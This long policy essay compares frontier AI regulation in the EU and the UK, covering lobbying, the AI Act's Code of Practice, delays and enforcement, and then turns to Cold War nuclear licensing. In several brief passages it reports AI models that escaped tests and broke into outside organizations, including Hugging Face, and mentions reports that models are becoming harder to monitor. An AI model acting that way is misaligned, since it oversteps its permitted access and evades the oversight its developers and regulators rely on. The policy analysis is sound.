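The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, drafted the AI Act in 2021 as a law about how people use AI. The draft banned a few uses and set strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). By autumn 2023, the Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, wanted a stricter tier of rules for the most capable models. These rules would have included adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023).

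On 9 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for these models at a meeting of a technical committee. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The three governments then circulated a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted by Reuters in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would have published data sheets on their models, including the results of any bias studies, Agence Europe reported. They would have faced no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The proposal was closer to a voluntary commitment than to a binding rule, despite the word "mandatory".

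Two European start-ups had pressed for this. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, told its government that the law should cover applications of AI but not the models themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that the company's founder met the entire German cabinet at a retreat in August 2023. In France, Mistral put Cédric O, a former digital minister close to President Emmanuel Macron, in charge of its EU lobbying. Social Europe credits O with a key role in turning the French government against the rules.

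Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued on principle against regulating models themselves. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2023). He compared models to the programming language C, which governments do not ban, although they ban malware written in it. The comparison looks weaker now than it did in 2023, because in July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a company's computers during a test, which a programming language cannot do. This happened before anyone had built an application that a regulator could inspect.

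Mistral also said that the rules would handicap European start-ups against American giants, though it denied wanting to block regulation. O warned that the law could kill the company. China came up less often, but Macron mentioned it in a speech in Toulouse days after negotiators reached a deal that December. He said that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer invent, and that France and Britain were both very far behind the Chinese and the Americans.

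The three governments lost on the main point. The final law, which the Parliament approved in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, has binding duties and fines for developers of the most capable models. Codes remain in it only as a way for companies to show that they are meeting those duties. European start-ups still gained from the compromise. The Commission said at the time that the compute threshold for the stricter tier covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, which left Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it. But in July 2024 Mistral released a model that the research group Epoch AI estimates took about twice the threshold amount of compute to train.

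### What the law requires of developers

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law presumes that a model falls into this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold that are just as capable.

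For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also:

- evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attackers.

The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They also include threats to fundamental rights, which California's frontier law leaves out.

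A developer doesn't need a license to train or release a model, but the AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or take it off the European market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

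These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them for another year, as Tech Policy Press explains. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Draghi report and Vance's speech in Paris

Less than six weeks after the Act came into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's economic decline that the Commission had requested. *The future of European competitiveness* (September 2024) compared Europe with the United States and China. It said that about 70% of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States, and that the EU had around 100 laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. Draghi listed the AI Act among the laws whose overlaps could hold European companies back.

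Those figures show that Europe is behind, but the AI Act can't be the cause, since none of its duties applied before 2025. Draghi also blamed a shortage of investment and a fragmented European market, and repealing the Act would do little about either.

Vice President Vance made the American version of the argument at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. He attacked "excessive regulation" and said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He said the United States would not accept foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies, and he warned other countries against partnering with authoritarian regimes on AI, an obvious reference to China. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

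At the same summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, rejected the idea that Europe was too late and that the United States and China had already won. She announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment. That week the Commission also said it would withdraw a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The timing suggests that the new mood influenced the decision, but the Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and governments had been stuck on it for more than two years.

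### The call for a pause and the Code of Practice

On 3 July 2025, a month before the duties on general-purpose models began, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on both these duties and the rules on high-risk uses. The companies, which included Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, complained of unclear and overlapping laws. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, answered the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period, and there was neither for general-purpose models.

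The Commission published the Code of Practice for these models a week later. Independent experts had drafted it, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk and expands the Act's short list of duties into detailed commitments. Signatories write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on a model before releasing it, and in most cases bring in outside evaluators. Unlike SB 53, the Code requires them to report any theft of a model's weights within five days, even if nobody gets hurt.

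Signatories must also make particular people responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, and give them enough staff, money and compute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a guide to this commitment.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the Code, though Google warned that the Act and the Code could slow Europe down. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which suggests that safety duties are not the part developers find unacceptable. None of the large Chinese developers was among the first signatories.

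Companies that refuse to sign, such as Meta, must still meet the same legal duties and show the AI Office how they do so. Signing gives companies only limited protection, because a developer is legally presumed to comply only if it follows formal European standards. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

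### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The campaign for a pause had more success with the rest of the Act. In September 2025 Draghi called for a pause in the coming rules on high-risk uses until their drawbacks were clearer, but said the earlier stages had gone fairly smoothly and the Code had helped. Two months later the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the completion of technical standards, with a final deadline for each group of rules. The Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead.

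The European Parliament gave the amendments final approval on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). They took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
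| Commission's power to investigate and fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes nonconsensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

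*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that the Omnibus rolled back nothing that already applied. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more rules to enforce, including those for many products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It delayed and softened some duties, mostly for ordinary businesses. Makers of machinery, for instance, no longer face two overlapping sets of safety rules.

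Fear of falling behind does not fully explain the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards that companies need to comply with the high-risk rules. Even a government with no interest in the AI race might have hesitated to fine a hospital supplier before those standards existed. Raposo (2026), who criticizes the Act's burdens, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels only gained time.

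The frontier rules probably survived because fewer Europeans had to comply with them. The high-risk rules apply to banks, manufacturers and employers across the EU, while the duties on models with systemic risk apply to a handful of developers, most of them American. By November 2025 those duties were also in force, and most of the companies concerned had signed the Code. As in California, the rules were easier to keep once developers had largely agreed to their requirements.

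### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

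The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Companies must answer such requests, and the Commission can fine a company solely for ignoring a second one.

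Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public over specific incidents.

In October the Office sent requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had broken into three organizations during tests. Both companies had already voluntarily provided documents, which the Office considered insufficient (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The following month the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

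Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Any case would face a serious legal obstacle, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and both companies' incidents happened in tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but lawyers doubt that the Act covers such research. This is a bad gap in a law about loss of control, since a developer may first discover during testing that it can't contain a model. California's law is somewhat broader, because it covers models that large developers use only internally.

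Some critics want the Commission to do more. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament from von der Leyen's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also summarizes a New York Times investigation, which found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that small budgets and staff had hampered enforcement. So the race argument may do more damage to the frontier rules now than it did in the legislature, because a government can leave a duty in the statute and still hire too few people to check compliance.

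### When the likely winner is an ally

The AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, so the Act also binds the American developers that Europeans fear losing to. It would put Europe further behind only if it delayed European developers more than American ones. It might well delay American developers more, because they build most of the models above the threshold. Mistral can fairly reply that the same paperwork takes up more of a small company's time, but that supports lighter duties for small developers, not an exemption for large ones.

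A foreign developer could also keep its models out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models that handle both images and text from the EU. It blamed unpredictable regulation, although its main dispute was over privacy law. Such a decision deprives European businesses of a tool but does not slow the American developer's work. Strict rules are therefore more likely to slow Europe's use of AI than to make it lose a lead in building it.

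The final premise, that falling behind is worse than the harm a rule prevents, is also harder to defend. Mistral AI, in a manifesto introduced by Mensch, warns that reliance on "foreign dominance" could bring surveillance, economic decline and strategic weakness. Europeans who distrust the Trump administration have more reason to fear these real dangers than they did in 2023. But believers in the dominance doctrine fear that China would use AI to win a war, and few people expect the United States to do that to Europe. If Europe would likely lose less by falling behind, a rule doesn't have to prevent as much harm to be worth having.

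Americans can still use the race argument against the EU. If the AI Act slows OpenAI and Google, it reduces their lead over Chinese developers that sell mainly at home, and Europe might be worse off in a world where China leads. But most of the American developers signed the Code, so the extra delay is probably small.

An ally also has more ways to apply pressure. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory toward American companies. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) predicted that the new enforcement powers would add to those tensions. A European official can therefore oppose fining OpenAI because of Washington's likely response, without believing that regulation makes a country lose the AI race.

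The EU's experience is direct evidence against the claim that legislatures can't pass binding frontier rules until China does. It is weaker evidence about Congress, which would be regulating leading American companies and risking a lead that Europe never had. According to the New York Times investigation, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided in September 2026 whether to tighten regulation, given the harm it might do if other countries did not follow. Meanwhile, they have been asking other governments for an international agreement, and Uuk reports that they renewed the effort after Trump's party lost the midterm elections.

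## The United Kingdom's promised frontier AI bill

Like the EU, the United Kingdom would mostly be regulating American companies if it made rules for frontier developers. In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, but nearly two and a half years later its government had not introduced a bill. Ministers gave several reasons for the delay but rarely cited China. They worried more about losing American investment and, by late 2026, access to American models.

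### The promise and the first delays

The government weakened the promise almost at once. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Its list of bills did not include one on AI. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had made a more definite pledge, quoted by PoliticsHome, to put voluntary safety codes "on a statutory footing" and make frontier developers release their safety data.

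Ministers had planned to publish a bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025, three Labour sources told The Guardian that it would not appear before the summer, because the government wanted to align itself with the Trump administration. Ministers were also reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The official position had not changed, and in a written answer to Parliament on 31 March, a junior minister still described a clear "ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful systems (Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

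A dispute over copyright delayed the bill again. The government had proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, which infuriated musicians, authors and newspapers. In June 2025 The Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted one "comprehensive" bill on both copyright and safety, which would not be ready before the next King's Speech.

In July the official wording changed too. Clark (2025) was asked whether the government would give its AI testing body legal powers, and replied in *AI Security Institute* that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by existing regulators. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the House of Lords nearly the same answer in October. This policy is sensible for software that screens job applicants, since an employment regulator can check how companies use it. But it works badly for frontier models,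 which can do damage before anyone has put them to use. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Labour's manifesto had promised one. By the time Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, Labour faced mounting criticism for not keeping that promise, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*.

### The Paris summit and the renamed Institute

Britain and the United States had already moved closer on AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, where both declined to sign the declaration. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. It denied that it was following Washington. A Labour MP told The Guardian that Britain had little choice but to follow, and that American companies might stop working with the AI Safety Institute if the government seemed too restrictive.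 The declaration was not binding, so signing it would not have placed any legal duty on Britain.

Three days later Kyle renamed that body the AI Security Institute (AISI). The previous government had set it up in 2023 to test advanced models. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the Institute's work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also presented the change as a way to increase public confidence in AI and so help the economy grow, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. AI Now criticized the Institute's closer ties with the military, warning that frontier models can themselves endanger national security.

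Ending the Institute's work on bias probably pleased the Trump administration but did little to weaken the case for a frontier bill. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse. He also told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which would include Chinese ones.

### American investment

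During Trump's state visit in September 2025, Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, which is not legally binding. It called for "pro-innovation" AI policies and closer work between AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time, including £22 billion from Microsoft. Ministers had just celebrated these pledges and had good reason not to antagonise the companies, although the deal did not forbid a frontier AI law.

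Delaying the AI bill did not protect Britain from American pressure. That December the United States suspended the deal because of disputes over trade, including British food standards and a tax on digital services.

A frontier law probably would not have driven much investment away, either. Most of the large American developers had signed the EU's Code of Practice. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in the United States, and that some data center projects face a 15-year wait for a grid connection. A company deciding where to build would presumably care more about either of these problems than about a duty to report accidents.

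### Support for a bill

The British public seems to want stronger regulation. In a survey of about 3,500 people that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, 72% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a harmful AI product. The survey did not measure whether people would still want stronger regulation if it meant Britain lost investment or access to new models.

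More than 100 parliamentarians from several parties later called for binding rules in a campaign by the advocacy group ControlAI. The campaign urged Keir Starmer, then prime minister, to resist American pressure (City AM, *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*). In September 2026 a group of peers asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). That month the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. The government would not support it but was "exploring" narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

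The most detailed proposals came from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had a Labour majority. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in British law. Developers do not have to give the government access to their models, report serious incidents or prove that a model is safe before release, and ministers have no power to halt a dangerous one. The committee recommended filling each gap and suggested a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Like Dorsey in the United States, it argued that rules would increase the use of AI by increasing trust.

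The committee also pointed out that AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. The committee's own July request to meet the Institute was not confirmed until September (Business and Trade Committee, 2026).

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports their warning that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently behave as its developers intend. The directors also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Their letter strengthens the case for a power to stop a model. It supports mandatory testing less clearly, because a model could pass every available test and still be dangerous.

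### The government's position in 2026

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not include an AI bill. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that AI appeared instead in a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products under controlled conditions. That measure aimed to help companies use AI, whereas the manifesto had promised to impose duties on the companies that build it.

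Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. The government then sounded more open to a law. In September, a spokesperson said that ministers "should not assume" the existing framework would always be sufficient, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

Narayan was less encouraging at Labour's autumn conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centers to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought he was overstating the law. Developers can train on material they own or license, and those who copy without permission usually risk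 a civil lawsuit rather than prosecution. But if Narayan is even roughly right, a frontier law would slow very few developers in Britain. The American race argument depends on the premise that a rule would noticeably delay domestic companies, which would then be false.

In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said no country could meet the challenges of AI alone. To stress the importance of expert institutions such as AISI, he recalled that Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors in 1833, after earlier laws had failed because nobody enforced them. However, Parliament created those inspectors by law and gave them power to enter the mills, while AISI has to ask developers for access.

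Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human control. He proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to reach when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants developers to report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. The Commons committee had asked for much the same in British law twelve days earlier.

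Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds explained on 6 December why the government would not pass a frontier AI law. He told the BBC that it would be counterproductive if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models". *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. Days earlier, the head of MI6 had called for such testing to become the norm. Officials reportedly feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

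### Would developers withhold their models?

Losing early access would make it harder for Britain to fix security flaws in time. According to Cavanaugh and Singer, AISI was the only body outside the United States that received early access to Anthropic's Mythos models from the company in 2026. But Anthropic could end this access at any time, with or without a British law.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no frontier law, so its 7% must have other causes, perhaps including data protection law. Even if the AI Act explained the entire difference between Britain and the EU, it would have affected only about one release in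 25. Those releases could include important models, though, and a company would lose less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU, because Britain is a smaller market.

A company will normally stay if its profits from British customers exceed the extra cost of obeying British law. That cost would be small if Parliament copied duties that developers already have in California or the EU, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. Britain could therefore fill several of the gaps the committee identified with little risk of driving companies away. A power to block releases would be riskier, because developers might fear long delays.

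### What a British law could reach

The Commons committee says that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Its chair, Liam Byrne, also says that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Both claims are right, because a country's power over a foreign developer depends on what that country requires the developer to do.

| Possible duty | Power over a developer based abroad |
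|---|---|
| Test a model before selling it in Britain | Strong, since Britain can ban the sale |
| Report serious incidents | Strong if the company has British customers, but hard to check |
| Control a model used only inside the company | Weak unless the work takes place in Britain |
| Stop people from using a dangerous open model | Weak once anyone can download the weights |

As an example of the first kind of power, Narayan said Britain had stood up to "the richest man in the world", evidently Elon Musk, over AI-generated intimate images, and that its position had prevailed in practice. A lawsuit by the photo agency Getty Images against the developer Stability AI shows how much weaker British law is when training happens abroad. Getty dropped its claim over training after accepting there was no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

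Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, so a British law could regulate some frontier development directly. But Google could move that work elsewhere, which makes the fear of losing investment more realistic in its case than for developers whose main laboratories are in California.

The government has sought some power over foreign developers. On 19 October 2026 it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and health. Smith, who opposes the amendment, says it would let ministers inspect an AI company anywhere in the world and make it test its models if an essential service relied on them. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the more modest aim of finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing more of them, with detailed rules to follow after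 consultation. The amendment is much narrower than the promised frontier bill, but it is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's view that no country could pass such a bill by itself.

### How much China matters in Britain

According to *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026), Reynolds said the most advanced models appear first in the United States and later in China. He was arguing that a British law could not control what happens in either country, not that it would help China win. As with the EU, keeping a new American model out of the UK would not slow its developer's research.

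DSIT's *AI Security Institute*, a ministerial statement about the renamed Institute, urged democracies to "maintain our leadership in AI", which was the closest the British government came to the American argument. The Commons committee worried instead that, because Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, British companies could come to rely on cheap Chinese models that no British regulator can recall.

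China has probably influenced the British bill mainly through its effect on US policy. The Trump administration resists AI rules partly because of China, and British ministers have avoided rules partly to stay on good terms with the administration and American companies. Britain's delay is therefore not strong independent evidence that rivalry with China stops legislatures from acting. If Congress passed a binding frontier law, British ministers would have much less to fear from copying it, even if China did nothing.

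The Manchester Compact depends on China more directly. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global rules but needs both the United States and China to take part. If ministers refuse to legislate until global rules are agreed, either country can delay a British law by staying out.

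## Nuclear power, spaceflight and supersonic aircraft in the Cold War

During the Cold War, the United States faced a hostile rival with thousands of nuclear weapons, and American leaders talked about technological races at least as much as they do now. Congress still imposed binding safety rules on nuclear power and private spaceflight, and it stopped funding a supersonic airliner while the Soviet Union, Britain and France were building theirs. Rivalry did the most harm to safety in nuclear power, where one agency had to both promote and regulate the industry.

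### From a government monopoly to licensed reactors

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as relations with the Soviet Union were breaking down. The law set up a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), gave the government a virtual monopoly on atomic technology and left no room for commercial use. These controls were far stricter than any rule AI companies face today, although their purpose was to keep secrets and build weapons rather than to protect the public.

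By 1954 the same rivalry was pushing Congress the other way. Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that forecasts showed no immediate need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that other countries would develop it first. Both were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and they drew their account of these early years from a longer book by George Mazuzan and Walker. They quote AEC commissioner Thomas Murray, who warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and said that countries short of energy would move toward the Soviet Union if the Soviets won. Murray also announced a program to build a full-scale power reactor, in a Chicago speech that *Time* called momentous.

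Britain and, on a smaller scale, the Soviet Union beat the United States to commercial nuclear power, according to American Heritage's *Coming on Line*. Losing that race seems to have done the United States little lasting damage, since by the mid-1970s it was by far the leading supplier of nuclear fuel and materials to other countries.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies, mostly to keep America ahead. It also required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to protect the public from radiation. A company needed a permit to build a reactor, then a license to load fuel and start operating it. The AEC would grant the license only if the plant fully met its safety requirements. No American law has required a frontier AI developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model.

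Congress therefore did not think that a licensing system would make the United States lose the race. But companies had a reason to accept licenses in 1954 that AI developers do not have now. Companies had no right to run a commercial reactor before the new law, so it gave them more freedom, whereas a licensing law for frontier models would take away freedom that developers already have.

### One agency to promote and regulate

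The AEC had to build nuclear weapons, encourage a private nuclear industry and protect people from that industry's hazards. Its leaders worried a great deal about overregulating. Willard Libby, a commissioner, said in 1955 that the greatest danger was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

They also lacked the knowledge to write detailed rules. Nobody had much experience of how steel would hold up inside a power reactor, or how to limit people's exposure to radiation after a large accident. The AEC judged each application separately and gave a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not pose an undue risk, which left plenty of room for optimistic judgments.

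The hurry to develop civilian nuclear power came partly from competition with the Soviet Union and partly from embarrassment about the bomb. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1963 that determination to prove the atom had a peaceful use had led to excessive advocacy, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. Officials also relied heavily on experts who believed in the technology. Balogh's *Chain Reaction* (1991), a history of commercial nuclear power from 1945 to 1975, examines why Americans came to depend so much on experts after the war and why the experts lost authority in the 1970s.

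Walker and Wellock think the AEC considered growth more urgent than safety, though not more important. Officials could easily assume that scientists would solve the remaining safety problems in time, but not that companies would build reactors.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from central Detroit and 30 from central Toledo. The plant, later known as Fermi, was to be a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it consumes. Engineers knew much less about breeders than about reactors cooled with ordinary water.

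The AEC asked its outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to review the plan. They reported privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. They also doubted that the company could answer their questions on its own schedule.

In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House hearing that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. Murray disclosed the advisers' doubts the next day. The AEC then refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. It would give a copy to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency for Congress, only if the committee kept it confidential.

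The AEC's staff were more optimistic than the advisers, because the company had promised to run tests. The commissioners granted the permit on 2 August by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional" to stress that the company had to resolve the doubts before it could operate the plant. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but he said waiting "might delay a very important program".

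Murray cast the only vote against. He had also given one of the starkest warnings about the Soviet Union winning the nuclear power race, so a person could believe in the race and still reject a weak safety case.

Rivalry contributed to the decision mainly by making the AEC afraid of looking slow. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore, both Democrats on the Joint Committee, proposed that the government build six pilot reactors. Supporters said the country was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. Congress narrowly defeated the bill, but Strauss, who wanted private companies to lead, still needed their projects to show progress. The Fermi permit therefore came partly from an American argument about public and private power, in which both sides cited the race to support their positions.

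Several labor unions challenged the permit, saying the reactor threatened their members' health, safety and property. *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, describes how a federal appeals court set the permit aside. The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated it by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The majority accepted that the AEC could wait to make its full safety finding until the company applied to operate the plant. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that by then the company would have spent millions and the momentum would be on its side.

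In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the finished reactor, and some of the fuel melted. The accident injured nobody, but it supported the advisers' complaint that engineers had too little experience with the design.

### Safety rules in exchange for insurance

The Fermi dispute also produced new rules. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, who chaired the Joint Committee, wanted to give the safety advisers a basis in law, publish their reports on license applications and require a public hearing on every proposed reactor. The AEC opposed all three, so Anderson attached them to a bill that the agency and the industry badly wanted.

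That bill became the Price-Anderson Act of August 1957. Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other industry, but an accident near a city could cost far more. General Electric said it would stop work on a plant it was building in Illinois unless the government helped. Under the Act, the government promised another $500 million per accident, a figure Anderson chose rather arbitrarily.

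By limiting companies' liability, the Act weakened their financial reason to be careful. But it gave the public access to safety advice that the AEC had tried to keep secret a year earlier. Congress made similar bargains when it gave industries a single national rule in return for federal duties. In this case, the members of Congress who most wanted to speed up nuclear power were willing to make licensing slower and more open.

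The arms race led to another tightening of the rules. American, Soviet and British weapons tests spread radioactive fallout over populated areas, which frightened the public in the late 1950s. Scientific bodies lowered the exposures they recommended, and the AEC made the new limits binding from January 1961. Workers could receive an average of 5 rem a year (the rem measures radiation's effect on the body), and individual members of the public a tenth of that. The tests also made people more suspicious of radiation from any source, including power plants. Citizens' protests soon helped stop reactors proposed for New York City and for a site near the San Andreas fault in California.

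### Cooling systems, Calvert Cliffs and the end of the AEC

From the mid-1960s, the Soviet Union had little influence on the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) safety decisions. General Electric and Westinghouse were competing so hard that they sold some plants at a loss, and utilities ordered 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600% while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%. The average wait for a construction permit rose from a year to more than 18 months.

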